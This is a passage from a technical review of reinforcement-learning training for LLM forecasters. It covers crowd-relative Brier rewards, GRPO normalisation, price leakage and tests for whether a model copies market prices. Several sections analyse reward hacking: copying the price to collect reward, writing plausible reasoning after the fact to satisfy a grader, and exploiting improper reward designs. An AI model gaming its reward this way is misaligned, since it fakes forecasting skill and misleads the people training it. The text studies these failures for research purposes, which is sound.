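Ye and colleagues prove that, for proper scores in general, subtracting the group average doesn't change the direction of the expected update. It only shrinks the update slightly, because each attempt is part of the average it is compared with. Their system, AlphaBet, trains on the plain Brier score with 16 attempts per group, so the update shrinks to 15/16 of its size. The proof assumes that all attempts at a question use the same evidence, but real attempts often read different articles. The crowd's score cancels out even without that assumption.

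Standard GRPO then divides the differences by the group's standard deviation. The crowd's score still cancels, but Ye and colleagues show that this step can change which forecast training favors.

For example, suppose an event has a true probability of 0.80 and a group is split between forecasts of 0.75 and 0.85. If the event happens, the higher forecast has the better Brier score by 0.04. If it doesn't, the higher forecast is worse by 0.16. The advantage is four times as likely as the disadvantage but a quarter of the size, so they balance and there is no net push away from 0.80. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two gaps equal. Because the higher forecast still scores better four times out of five, training then pushes the model upward.

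Under Ye and colleagues' formula for large groups, the target in this example moves from 0.80 to about 0.94. The odds rise from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, which squares the correct odds. Because the target depends on the model's current forecasts, it becomes more extreme as the model approaches it.

The distortion was overconfidence in their experiments, though it needn't always be. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, with and without the division, under both a Brier and a logarithmic reward. The division made both scores progressively worse during training. The model picked the right outcome about as often as before, but its probabilities were too extreme. When training a model to disagree with a price, this overconfidence is a more serious problem than whether to subtract the crowd's score, because it produces confident disagreement without new information.

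### Why copying would come first

Suppose the average squared error, measured against the true probabilities, is 0.030 for a model's own estimates, 0.005 for the market price, and 0.004 for the best combination of the two. Switching to the price improves the model's expected score by 0.025. Learning the best combination improves it by only another 0.001, so copying the price captures 96% of the available improvement.

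Copying the price is also simpler, since the same behavior works on every question, while improving on the price requires working out when to move, in which direction and how far. The gain from improving on it is also much harder to detect. For questions near 50%, and assuming the model's errors are roughly unrelated to the price's, the gain from copying would be two standard errors above zero after about 240 questions. The extra gain from the best combination of the price and the model's own forecast would take about 4,000 questions to reach that level.

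ForecastBench suggests a less lopsided ratio, at least for the strongest systems. On Dominus's figures, moving from a typical price-hidden run to copying the freeze value improves the Brier score by about 0.150, and reaching Cassi's level improves it by another 0.030. But those scores come from different systems, so they don't show how one model progresses through training. The claim that copying comes first is a prediction from arithmetic, and someone could test it by saving copies of a model throughout training and measuring each copy's distance from the price and incremental log-likelihood. If it is right, the distance should fall well before the incremental log-likelihood rises.

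Once a model mostly copies, GRPO has little left to work with. If all 16 attempts answer 0.60, their scores are identical and the update is zero. If 15 answer 0.60 and one answers 0.65, everything depends on that one attempt, and a single outcome decides whether training makes it more or less likely. (Dividing by the standard deviation would turn that small difference into a large update, but its direction would still depend on the one outcome.)

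Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, describe a related weakness of forecasting as a training task. A model can earn a good reward for a forecast with no reasoning behind it, whereas it is very hard to solve a mathematics problem without sound intermediate steps. They worry mainly about models drifting toward 0% and 100%. Copying the crowd is a safer shortcut of the same kind, and it is harder to object to because the resulting forecasts are good.

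They suggest adding other rewards, such as a second model's score for the reasoning, or scores on questions related to the main one. For an election, one might be whether a candidate will lead the polls in October. If no market covers that question, the model has no price to copy, so its reward depends more on its own work. Having a second model judge the reasoning seems less promising, because a model can copy a number and then write plausible reasoning for it.

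### How noisy is the reward for a good disagreement?

Take a price of 0.60 and a model that correctly forecasts 0.65. It gains 0.0375 when the event happens and loses 0.0625 when it doesn't. The average gain is 0.0025. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's formula for the variance of the reward is

variance = 4q(1 − q)(m − p)²,

which gives a standard deviation of about 0.048, or 19 times the average gain. The average would reach two standard errors above zero after roughly 1,450 independent questions. Even then, the test would miss a real gain about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, by their one-sided 5% test, the model would need about 2,250 questions.

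When a model moves from the crowd's price to the correct probability, its average gain in score grows with the square of the move, while the standard deviation of the gain grows only in proportion to the move. Detecting a ten-point correction therefore takes about a quarter as many questions as detecting a five-point one. Skill at disagreeing is hardest to detect when the price is already good, which is also the situation models most often face.

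Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that 348 forecasts are enough to detect an average gain of 0.02 and 1,392 to detect 0.01, assuming typical moves of 15 points. The first figure is optimistic, because a forecaster who moves 15 points and lands exactly on the true probability gains only 0.0225, so averaging 0.02 would require getting nearly every move right. In their own simulation, three artificial forecasters had access to the true probabilities, with some error. After about 350 predictions, their average gains were only 0.003 to 0.005, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

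More attempts at the same question don't fix this, because they all share its outcome. Ye and colleagues created 3,965 training tasks from 1,028 events by asking about each event on several dates. The extra dates expose the model to different evidence, but there are still only 1,028 outcomes. Lee, Yang and colleagues say earlier training sets had about 10,000 questions and argue that public databases and news could supply enough to exceed 100,000. But most of the added questions would have no market price, so they couldn't directly teach a model when to disagree with the market.

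Training can strengthen a habit before there is good evidence that it works, and small effects accumulate when the same kind of departure from the crowd's forecast repeatedly improves the score. A model might learn that political prices tend to be too close to 50%, because the same correction applies to hundreds of markets. Learning to spot a report that traders have overlooked seems harder, since the next overlooked report will look different.

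### Rewards that do change the incentive

Several natural ways of reshaping the crowd-relative reward to make it stricter or more encouraging stop it from favoring the true probability.

| Reward | Price | True probability | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd's Brier score minus the model's | any | q | q |
| Fixed bonus for beating the crowd | 0.70 | 0.60 | anything above 0.70 |
| Crowd's score minus the model's, losses cut off at zero | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
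| One minus the ratio of the model's score to the crowd's | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Model's log score minus the crowd's | any | q | q |

*Best forecasts calculated from the expected reward on a single question.*

Suppose a model earns a fixed bonus of one point whenever its Brier score beats the crowd's, and nothing otherwise. The crowd's forecast is 0.70 and the true probability is 0.60. Any forecast above 0.70, whether 0.71 or 0.99, wins the point if the event happens, which is 60% of the time. Forecasting the true 0.60 wins it only 40% of the time. So the model earns more on average by forecasting above the crowd, even though the true probability is lower.

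*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* describes a similar procedure used in practice. To build training data for GPT-4, the researchers generated 73,632 pieces of reasoning with forecasts and kept only those that beat the crowd's Brier score. Because this selection could make the model overconfident, they discarded forecasts more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's and averaged each remaining forecast with the crowd's. This left 13,253 examples.

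Those precautions reduce the bias but don't remove it. Suppose the crowd's 0.70 is exactly right and the model's forecasts are evenly split between 0.60 and 0.80. The filter keeps the 0.80s when the event happens and the 0.60s when it doesn't, so the surviving forecasts average 0.74. Averaging them with the crowd brings that down to 0.72, which is still two percentage points too high, so the model would learn to exaggerate slightly.

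A trainer might cut off losses at zero to get a model that stays too close to the crowd to try other forecasts. If the market price and the true probability are both 0.70, a model that answers 0 gains 0.49 the 30% of the time that the event doesn't happen and loses nothing otherwise, so its expected reward is 0.147. Answering 1 has an expected reward of 0.063, and the honest answer of 0.70 earns zero. The best strategy is to call a likely event impossible, because the crowd's error is largest when the unlikely outcome happens.

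Dividing the model's Brier score by the crowd's on each question expresses improvement as a percentage, but it can reward the model for moving away from a correct price. When the crowd correctly prices an event at 0.70, its score is 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so the division magnifies the model's errors in the first case and shrinks them in the second. The model then gets its best expected score by forecasting 0.93, which appears to improve on the crowd by 43%.

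This is the same mistake as dividing by the group's standard deviation. A trainer can safely add or subtract a quantity that the model doesn't control, even if it depends on the outcome. But multiplying or dividing by a quantity that depends on the outcome makes one outcome count for more than the other, which changes the best forecast.

Computing the ratio from averages over many questions, as *TimeSeek* does, largely removes the problem because one outcome then hardly changes the denominator. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* still argues for the difference, on the grounds that the ratio is biased and fragile in small samples.

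**Betting.** Log-wealth betting is an exception among the more elaborate rewards. Imagine a bettor who puts a share p of their money on "yes" at price m and the rest on "no" at price 1 − m. Ignoring fees, their money is multiplied by p/m if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − m) if it doesn't. The logarithm of that multiple is

log(probability the model gave to what happened) − log(probability the price gave to it).

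This is a difference of two log scores. The log score is proper and the price term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the bettor's wealth grows fastest, on average, when p = q. A bettor who copies the price ends with the money they started with. If the price is 0.60 and the model correctly forecasts 0.70, the bettor's money grows by a geometric average of about 2% per bet. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a benchmark and training environment for forecasting agents, reports the difference in log scores as "information-α".

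Programmers limit how bad a log score can get, usually by treating any probability below 0.001 as 0.001. Ye and colleagues show that this limit makes the score slightly improper. A forecaster who thinks an event has a 0.05% chance gets a better expected score by answering 0, because the penalty for being wrong stops growing below 0.001. This affects only extreme forecasts, which are common in prediction markets.

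A bettor with any edge maximizes expected profit by staking everything on it, so profit, unlike its logarithm, doesn't reveal the probability they believe. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov add that profit depends on timing and bet size. They cite a 57-day trial in which six models traded real money. All six lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi, while the average loss on Polymarket was about 1%. That gap probably reflects trading conditions more than forecasting.

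### When the subtraction makes a difference

The crowd's score cancels out only when a training method compares attempts at the same question. Some methods use one attempt per question and compare its reward with an average over many questions. Others collect many transcripts and train on the best-scoring ones. In both cases, subtracting the crowd's score affects what the model learns from.

Suppose a model forecasts 5% for an event that the market prices at 2%, and the event doesn't happen. It also forecasts 60% for an event priced at 50%, and that event does happen. The model's Brier scores are 0.0025 and 0.16, where lower is better, so the first forecast scores far better, mostly because the question was easy. With a crowd-relative reward, which is the market's Brier score minus the model's, the first forecast earns −0.0021 and the second earns +0.09, so the second ranks higher.

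Subtracting the crowd's score can also reduce noise in the reward. The plain Brier score is equivalent to a crowd-relative reward with a crowd that always answers 50%, because that crowd scores 0.25 whatever happens. By Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's formula, the noise from the outcome is proportional to the distance between the model's forecast and the crowd's. Subtracting the real crowd's score therefore reduces this noise when the model's forecast is closer to the crowd's than to 50%. This cuts the standard deviation to an eighth for a forecast of 0.90 and a price of 0.85, but makes it five times as large for a forecast of 0.55 and a price of 0.80. A good forecaster that sees the price will usually benefit, but a weak one working without the price may not.

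Choosing the best transcripts by crowd-relative reward favors forecasts that disagreed with the crowd and got lucky, just as choosing them by plain Brier score favors easy questions. Suppose the crowd correctly prices an event at 5%, a model says 30%, and the event happens. The model's reward is 0.41, which would probably put that transcript near the top of any batch, even though the forecast was bad and its expected reward was −0.0625. Training on every transcript, weighted by its reward, avoids this bias because the frequent losses from such forecasts count too.

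Abstention is the other case where the subtraction matters. A model that may decline to answer has to compare the reward for answering with the reward for declining. Suppose declining counts as a Brier score of 0.19, about what the crowd scored in Afifi and colleagues' test. A model then meets two questions:

- The price is 0.97 and correct, and the model would say 0.95. Its expected Brier score is 0.03, so it answers, although it would make the market's forecast slightly worse.
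- The price is 0.50 and the model correctly believes 0.60. Its expected Brier score is 0.24, so it declines, although its forecast would improve on the market's by 0.01.

Both decisions reverse if the reward is the model's score minus the crowd's and declining earns zero. The model should then answer when it expects to beat the crowd and otherwise leave the crowd forecast in place. Subtracting the crowd's score also still affects training under GRPO here. It doesn't cancel out when GRPO compares attempts, because it isn't subtracted from the attempts that decline.

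The score assigned to a declined question matters a lot. Afifi and colleagues' evaluation gives it a Brier score of 0.25, the same as answering 50%. This stops a model from improving its score by skipping hard questions, but it ignores the information in the market price. *TimeSeek* proposes training a model with Brier rewards while it learns when to search, predict or defer. If deferring means using the market price, its natural score is zero on the crowd-relative scale.

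### What the crowd's score is good for

The best argument for a crowd-relative reward is that it is easy to interpret. An average reward above zero means that the model beat the price on average, whereas an average Brier score of 0.12 is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions were. This makes the reward useful to track during training, even when it doesn't change the training. When the price is accurate, the reward can also help methods that compare across questions by removing much of the noise.

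Scoring a model against the crowd requires a price on every question, and the date of that price affects what a reward of zero means. If the reward uses a newer price than the prompt does, a model that exactly copies the prompt's price scores below zero on average, by about 0.0076 for the ten-day gap on ForecastBench. If the reward uses a price older than the news the model has read, the model can earn a positive reward for being up to date. Thinly traded markets add easy gains that may not carry over to markets with better prices. None of this changes the best forecast, but a trainer who takes a positive average reward as evidence of skill at disagreeing with the crowd could be badly misled.

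Treating the crowd forecast as the correct answer is very different from subtracting the crowd's score. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* argues for rewarding forecasts that are close to prices from busy markets, because single outcomes are noisy. When an event's true probability is near 50%, the outcome differs from that probability by about 0.25 in average squared error. With the illustrative price error from earlier, the figure for the market price is 0.005, a fiftieth as much.

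Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, describe the choice between outcomes and prices as a tradeoff between variance and bias. Errors in outcomes average out over many similar questions, but an error shared by all the prices does not. Lee, Yang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a simple simulation, in which prices are the better target for a small group of similar questions and outcomes become better as the group grows. With the illustrative figures, that change would come at around 50 questions if all the prices in a group were off in the same direction.

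If the price is also in the prompt, the model can earn a perfect score under this reward by copying it. Hiding the price makes the model estimate what traders would think, which could teach it a lot about forecasting, but the reward still couldn't teach it that traders were wrong. Lee, Yang and colleagues therefore recommend using prices alongside outcomes, for example by adding a penalty for straying from the market. With a squared penalty weighted equally with the Brier score, a model that sees a price of 0.60 and correctly believes the probability is 0.70 gets the best expected score by answering 0.65. This penalty would limit a weak model's errors, but it would also teach a strong model to move only halfway from the market price to its own better estimate.

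## What have forecasters trained on outcomes learned to do with a price?

Forecasters trained on outcomes have mostly learned nothing about prices, because their training prompts left out the price. Researchers usually take questions that have already resolved, give the model news from before the outcome, and reward it based on the Brier score of its forecast. This teaches the model to estimate probabilities from news. If it later sees a market price, its response comes from what it learned before this training or from habits that happen to carry over.

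### Models trained without the price

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained an open reasoning model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 Polymarket questions. For each question they picked a random date while the market was open and put news headlines from before that date in the prompt. They didn't supply the price, although a headline could have mentioned the odds. In a second round they added about 100,000 software-written questions, which had no market price.

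On 1,265 later questions, the original model had a Brier score of 0.215 (lower is better) and OpenAI's o1 had 0.202. The best of the trained models scored 0.190 when Turtel and colleagues averaged seven of its answers. Polymarket's prices at the same times scored 0.151, so training and averaging together closed about 40% of the gap between the original model and the market.

The forecasting company Mantic used a similar method on a larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and described it in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines. Mantic generated about 10,000 training questions with a language model and rewarded forecasts based on their Brier score. Before training, search agents researched each question and saved a summary for the prompt. On questions from Metaculus's AI tournament for the second quarter of 2025, training raised the model's score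 from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's. The tournament score is a rescaled log score on which always answering 50% gets 0. The increase means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to what actually happened rose from about 65% to 69%.

The post doesn't say whether the saved research included crowd forecasts or describe a filter for them. Some indirect evidence suggests that usable prices were rare. Most questions generated this way would have no market of their own, and Murphy describes the tournament questions as having no crowd estimate. The models' forecasts also differed enough that combining them improved the score, and the trained model got 40% of the weight in the best combination. When Xie and colleagues showed models the betting odds, the differences between those models' forecasts almost disappeared.

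Mantic doesn't compare the trained model with a price. The post reports that Mantic's system beat the community prediction in the Fall 2025 Metaculus Cup, but that system used models without this training.

Afifi and colleagues also discuss a 2026 conference paper by Jeen and colleagues that appears to cover the same experiment. The paper reports that training gained 7 points with the prepared research and only 3 without it, and describes searching during training as the natural next step. Ye and colleagues took that step with AlphaBet, whose training environment withholds market probabilities. They swapped the evidence that the trained and untrained models had collected, and found that training had improved both the search and the use of the evidence.

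Thinking Machines' published training recipe, *Forecasting with RL*, removes the market price from every prompt, even though the data set contains it. Training with the Brier reward improved the score of GLM-5.3, an open model, from 0.205 to 0.153 on 256 later questions. Always answering with the training questions' base rate would have scored 0.229. The recipe gives no score for the market prices, so it isn't clear how close the model came to the market's accuracy.

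### Worse than the market, but profitable

Turtel and colleagues also tested whether their models could make money. On every test question, a simulation bought one share of Yes if the model's forecast was above the price and one share of No if it was below. Each share cost the quoted price plus one cent for fees. The best trained model made $52 on $433 of bets, a second trained model made $54, and o1 made $39.

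A model can have a worse Brier score than the market and still make money, because the bet depends only on whether its forecast is above or below the price. Suppose the price is 0.50, the model's forecast is 0.90, and the true probability is 0.62. A Yes share costs 51 cents and is worth 62 cents on average, so the bet is good. But 0.90 is further from 0.62 than 0.50 is, so the model's expected Brier score is 0.064 worse than the market's.

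The trained model never saw the price, so its profits don't show skill at deciding when to depart from it. At most, they show that its forecasts contained some information that the prices lacked, which could help someone who has both the forecast and the price. Before fees, the bets earned about 5.1 cents each, so moving every price about five points toward the model's side would have improved Polymarket's Brier score by about 0.0026, from 0.151 to 0.148. That is the largest gain possible from a uniform shift, with its size chosen in hindsight. Tiwari and colleagues gained only 0.0004 on Polymarket by mixing in forecasts from four models.

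Almost all the profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%. On those questions, the model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied (interval 8.0 to 15.7), a return of about 20%. When the market was confident, betting against it did no better than chance. This fits the idea that models can help most where traders are undecided.

It is also where several less interesting explanations would show up:

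- The prices may have been poor. The only trading requirement was that a market had some volume. If the interval is an ordinary one for independent bets, it implies roughly 600 questions in this range, nearly half the test set. Some of those prices may have been near 50% because hardly anyone had traded yet. In such a market, a buyer might not find a share for one cent above the last quote.
- The events may mostly not have happened. If only about 38% of them did, a rule that always bought No would have had the same advantage without reading any news. The simulation doesn't include a rule like that for comparison.
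- Some headlines may have revealed the outcome. Turtel and colleagues had another model, OpenAI's o3, remove questions with leaked information, but any leaks it missed would pay best when the price was near 50%.

The profits are even weaker evidence about training, because all four models in the simulation made money, including the two that Turtel and colleagues had not trained, o1 and the original model. The $13 gap between the best of the trained models and o1 comes entirely from questions on which they took opposite sides. If they did so on a quarter of the questions, luck alone would typically produce a gap of about $14.

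### Training a model to predict the price

In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, an Oxford thesis, Amit Levy trained a model to predict the market price. He had first tested how much the randomness of outcomes interferes with learning, by training a small Qwen model on school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. In one version, the reward depended on the true answer. In the other, a problem whose answer was 60 counted as 100 with 60% probability and as 0 otherwise, like an event that either happens or doesn't. After 512 problems, the model got about 75% right in the first version and 65% in the second. A model rewarded only for formatting its answers correctly got about 67.5%, so training on random outcomes had produced no measurable improvement.

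Levy then gave small Qwen models news summaries for the 512 most heavily traded Polymarket questions and rewarded them for matching the price. The score for a forecast p at a price m is

m × log(p) + (1 − m) × log(1 − p),

where higher, meaning closer to zero, is better. The smallest model improved from −1.66 to −0.42, and the larger ones finished at −0.31 and −0.41. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without this training, scored −0.62.

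Always answering 50% would have scored −0.69, so more than three quarters of the smallest model's improvement could have come from no longer giving confident wrong answers. The best possible score is also below zero, since repeating a price of 10% exactly scores −0.33. Levy attributes the similar final scores of all three sizes to the limited information in the summaries, but the models could also have been approaching the best possible score, or learning that most of these markets had low prices. Comparing the final scores with the scores for repeating the price and for always giving one fixed guess would help distinguish these explanations.

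The price sometimes reached the model anyway. In a note added in October 2026, Levy reports that of 1,024 summaries written for two versions of the experiment, one contained the exact price and seven contained figures close to it. Four of these eight were in the version described here. Levy calculates that they could have changed the gap between two models by at most 0.039. That figure averages over all 512 questions, but the validation set had only 128. If all four summaries were in that set, the limit would be 0.156, still less than the trained models' lead over Claude, which read the same summaries.

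A more revealing case was a market on whether a ceasefire between Israel and Iran would break by July 11. The price was 0.6%, but the summary misreported events and concluded that the answer was Yes. The trained model answered 100%. According to Levy, incorrect summaries still consistently misled all the models at the end of training. Rewarding them for matching prices hadn't taught them to question what was in the prompt, which suggests they might also trust a stale or manipulated price.

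Levy also tried training on actual outcomes, with old versions of Wikipedia articles as the source of information. The models ended up answering 50% to every question. Levy blames the noise in the outcomes, and adds that dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation weakened these experiments. But that division usually pushes forecasts toward 0% or 100%, so it doesn't obviously explain the 50% answers. Turtel and colleagues successfully trained on outcomes with many more questions, so Levy's failure doesn't show that models can't learn forecasting this way.

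### When the model can find the price during training

In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained agents that could search the live web, and described no filter for market prices. The agents keep a notebook of their current probability, their evidence and what to look up next. Their reward comes from another language model, GLM-5.2, which grades each stage of the research against fifteen criteria, and it doesn't depend on outcomes. One criterion is whether the size of the forecast rests on a reasonable anchor, such as a base rate or a market price, and the instructions allow market odds as evidence. So an agent can earn some credit for openly using the price, but it can't earn a high grade by only copying it.

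The study's "Alpha" is the average of the market's Brier score minus the agent's. This is the same quantity as the crowd-relative reward, but the study uses it only for testing. On 126 Polymarket questions, Alpha was −0.087 for the untrained model with ordinary search tools and −0.059 with the notebook. Training on example transcripts raised it to −0.028, and reinforcement learning raised it to −0.012. The final agent had a Brier score of 0.147, compared with 0.134 for the market.

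An agent that copied the market's current price would have an Alpha of zero, so this progress could come from better research or from relying more on the price. The final deficit is also small for a test of this size. If the agent typically differed from the price by 15 points, the standard error would be about 0.010.

Two published cases show agents using the price:

- One agent had to forecast whether Airbnb's stock would reach $188 in a particular week. It started at 98% after finding a high of $189.33. It then noticed that the high might have come before the market opened, and it also found a market price that favored No. It finished at 45%, and the event didn't happen.
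- Another agent put only a 4% chance on the word "leprechaun" coming up in an episode of a television series. It then learned that a main character was half leprechaun, found a high Yes price on Polymarket, and explicitly used that price in its forecast. It finished at 95%, and the word came up.

Both agents ended up closer to the truth, but new evidence arrived alongside the price each time, so we can't tell how much the price contributed. These two cases also don't show whether training changed how the agents used the price.

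Foresight-32B would be a useful case because it is given the crowd forecast on ForecastBench, where it scored about as well as the price. It comes from Lightning Rod Labs, where three of the Turtel paper's authors work, so its training may have been similar. But that paper describes a different, smaller model, and it would be a guess to say that Foresight-32B trained without prices. If it did, its training never tested how it uses the crowd forecast. If it trained with prices, its result is some of the best available evidence on what such training achieves.

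### The missing comparison

| Study | Reward | Price in training | Price at test | Result (Brier score unless stated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | Brier | Not supplied | Not supplied | 0.190; market 0.151 |
| Mantic, in Thinking Machines' guest post | Brier | Unclear; prepared research could include it | Unclear, for the same reason | Log-based score of 45.8; no comparison with a price |
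| Thinking Machines' recipe, GLM-5.3 | Brier | Removed | Removed | 0.153; no comparison with the price |
| Ye and colleagues | Brier | Withheld | Withheld | 0.626, from 0.731 before training (scale for several possible answers) |
| Afifi and colleagues, main model | Brier | Tools hidden | Tested both ways | 0.254 hidden, about 0.21 available; crowd 0.189 |
| Afifi and colleagues, variant | Brier | Apparently available | Available | Calibration error 0.065 |
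| Levy's thesis | Closeness to the price | Used as the answer; leaked into a few prompts | Same | Measured against prices, not outcomes |
| Chai and colleagues | Graded research | Could be found by search | Could be found by search | 0.147; market 0.134 |
| Foresight-32B | Unclear | Unclear | Visible | Brier Index 82.3; price 81.5 |

None of these studies used a crowd-relative reward, but under GRPO the plain Brier reward produces the same update, so any model trained that way with the price in view is evidence about both rewards. (Turtel and colleagues' best model used a related method, ReMax, for which subtracting the crowd's score would change the noise in the updates but not their average.) Only the variant run by Afifi and colleagues seems to qualify, and we can't tell from its calibration error whether the model learned anything beyond submitting the price.

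One way to answer the question would be to train one copy of a model with the price visible and another with it hidden, then test each copy with and without the price. Nobody appears to have published this experiment with either reward, although new forecasting papers come out often enough that one could be easy to miss. The most important comparison would be between the two copies when both forecast without the price. If the copy trained with the price did worse, that would suggest it had learned less about forecasting because the price was available.

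Models don't need forecasting training to rely on a price. When Xie and colleagues showed the odds to five models, the models scored between 0.701 and 0.713 on a log scale where the odds scored 0.700. Four of the five beat the raw odds slightly, but adjusting the odds with a single number fitted to earlier races did about as well. A model that starts training with the price in view will therefore probably start close to copying it. GRPO's attempts would then barely differ, leaving little to learn from.

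Training without the price doesn't seem to remove a model's reliance on it. Afifi and colleagues' model lost about 0.04 without its price tools, both before and after training. Training did reduce its searches from 3.8 to 2.25 per question, so a model trained this way might look for a price less often but depend on it just as much when it finds one.

Training with the price visible could also discourage research, because research adds little once the model has the price. Suppose research improves a model's expected Brier score by 0.05 when the price is hidden and by 0.002 when it is visible. In Afifi and colleagues' setup, an attempt that never submits a forecast earns a reward of 0.55, while submitting the crowd's forecast would earn about 0.81. If longer research raised the chance of running out of turns by one percentage point, it would lower the expected reward by about 0.0026. That loss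 is much smaller than the gain from research when the price is hidden, but larger than the gain when it is visible, so a model that sees the price would earn more by copying it and stopping.

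## How can crowd information be removed or altered to test for copying?

Training one copy of a model with the market price visible and another with it hidden would show whether seeing the price interferes with learning to forecast. Measuring how much either copy relies on a price at test time also requires changing the price in the prompt and checking whether the forecast moves with it.

The full proposed test gives three versions of a model (untrained, trained with the price, trained without it) three kinds of prompt each (true price, no price, altered price). Researchers have run parts of this test, but nobody appears to have published the part that alters a market price.

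### Three versions of a model, three prompts

Both trained versions should start from the same model and get the same questions, news and reward, so that only the price differs. The table describes two extreme results, assuming that the untrained model scores slightly worse than the price in its prompt, as the typical ForecastBench run does.

| Trained with price | Tested with | Copier | Model with deviation skill |
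|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | True price | Same score as the price, a small gain on the untrained model | Better score than the price, a larger gain on the untrained model |
| Visible | No price | No gain on the untrained model, or a loss if training reduced its research | Usually a gain on the untrained model |
| Visible | Altered price | Follows the altered price one for one, more closely than the untrained model | Follows it about as far as real prices deserve, which could be more or less than the untrained model |
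| Hidden | True price | Close to the price's score, with little change from the untrained model | Better score than the price and the untrained model |
| Hidden | No price | A gain on the untrained model, since training rewarded forecasting without a price | The same gain |
| Hidden | Altered price | Follows the altered price about as closely as the untrained model | Follows it about as far as real prices deserve, although training never tested this |

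The version trained without the price is the baseline for unaided forecasting. If training improves its Brier score by 0.030 when both versions are tested without the price, but improves the score of the version trained with the price by only 0.005, then the second version probably learned to use the price and little else.

This comparison would miss one kind of skill. A model might learn that political prices are too close to 50% and push them outward, which would beat the true price but wouldn't help when there is no price to correct. Altering the price would reveal this skill, because the model's forecast would move more than the price in log-odds. If the model multiplies the price's log-odds by 1.2, it forecasts 0.38 when shown a price of 0.40 and 0.84 when shown 0.80.

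Training runs also differ by chance, so each version needs to be trained several times. For example, not all of Tran and Yu's small models ended up following the reference price.

Afifi and colleagues have come closest to this design. Their tests with and without price tools, before and after training, cover four of the nine combinations. But a model given a price tool may not use it, as happened with theirs on the Iran question, so the full test should put the price in the prompt.

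If the model can search, seeing the price may change both what it reads and how it interprets it. Ye and colleagues divide a forecaster's shortfall into an information gap, from evidence it could have found but didn't, and a reporting gap, from misjudging the evidence it did find. They compared the two gaps by swapping evidence between models, and the same method would work here. The versions trained with and without the price would each research a question with the price hidden, then forecast from their own evidence and from the other's. If the version trained with the price does badly with its own evidence but well with the other's, training probably hurt its research more than its judgment. Murphy similarly replayed the same saved evidence on 80 questions to compare several ways of updating a forecast.

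### Taking the price away

Deleting the price from the prompt measures how well a model forecasts on its own, but not how it uses a price. Two models could both score 0.20 without a price, but when shown one, the first might copy it while the second improves on it.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) gives its models only the wording of 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions, with no search or market data, which is about as much as a test can remove. It also calculates the score a forecaster would get by giving every question in a group the same probability, equal to the share of that group's events that happened. This baseline is useful in any test that hides prices, because a model that can't beat it may be getting nothing from the individual questions.

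Deleting a price from the prompt doesn't help if the model has memorized it, and a model may remember prices from after its stated training cutoff. GPT-4o's stated cutoff is October 2023, but Paleka and colleagues found that it seemed to know about a meeting that November when the prompt gave a later cutoff, though it could have guessed the date from earlier reports. They treat the model's release date as the only firm limit, so a test that hides prices should use markets that opened after that date.

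Once a model can search, the experimenter also has to block market sites, but prices still appear in news stories and search snippets. They can even appear on pages dated before the search cutoff, because a page's sidebars and ads may be newer than its stated date. Paleka and colleagues limited a search to January through September 2024, and one result, dated that January, mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced in October. A sidebar with current betting odds could get through the same way.

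Testing on markets that are still open, as the nightly benchmark in *AIA Forecaster* does, prevents the outcome from leaking. But it makes the price harder to hide, because the current odds may appear on many websites.

Filters can also remove too much. Murphy had a second model check 2,272 search results for information from after the forecast date, and it flagged 341. The agent's own filter had already caught 320 of those, but it had also thrown out 577 (about 30%) of the results that the second model considered clean. It rejected one page about typical June weather in Dijon because the page mentioned June 2025.

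If such a filter runs only when the price is hidden, the model loses much ordinary news along with the price, and it will look more dependent on the price than it is. The same filter should therefore run in every condition. It might be better to give the model a fixed collection of saved pages with reliable dates, which Paleka and colleagues suggest as a remedy for leaked outcomes. The experimenter could then delete the odds from an article and keep the rest, although a phrase like "the clear favorite" would still hint at the price.

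Questions with no market avoid most of this. But they are different questions, so a model that does worse on them might depend on the crowd or might find them harder. They also have no price to compare the model's forecasts with, and a related market may still reveal the odds. Questions that software writes from news articles can be too easy. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could get more than 80% right on one such set.

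### Changing the price

The experimenter can shift a price by a chosen amount or shuffle the prices so that each question gets another question's price. Shuffling keeps the overall mix of prices realistic, but it can attach a 3% price to a near certainty, which a sensible model will ignore. Swapping prices only between questions with similar blind forecasts (forecasts made without the price) avoids these absurd cases, but it makes the changes smaller and the test weaker. Shifts are easier to keep plausible. Their direction should be random so that the altered prices aren't systematically closer to the actual outcomes.

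Both methods share a flaw because the model's other evidence may reveal that the price is false. A model that reads about a collapsing coalition and sees a 10% price for an early election has good reason to distrust the number. Ignoring that price shows that the model noticed the conflict, but it may still follow ordinary prices closely. Smaller changes to the price reduce this problem.

Models sometimes change their answers even when the prompt stays the same, so the test also needs a repeat with the same price to measure how often that happens. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) added a fake news article to what forecasting models read. On stock questions, the article reversed 82% of the forecasts that had pointed the opposite way from it, but rerunning the same forecasts without the article also reversed 17% of them.

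Giving the model a stale price avoids inventing a number, because the price was real on an earlier date. However, many prices hardly move, and those that do often move because of news the model can also read. Suppose the price was 0.40 a month ago and is 0.70 today, and a model that sees the old price answers 0.60. It may have started from 0.40 and adjusted for the news, or it may have reached 0.60 from the news alone. Rerunning the question with an invented price of 0.20 would help distinguish these, because only a model that used the price should change its answer.

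Another method is to ask for a forecast, reveal the price and ask again. The weight on the price is then

(second forecast − first forecast) / (price − first forecast).

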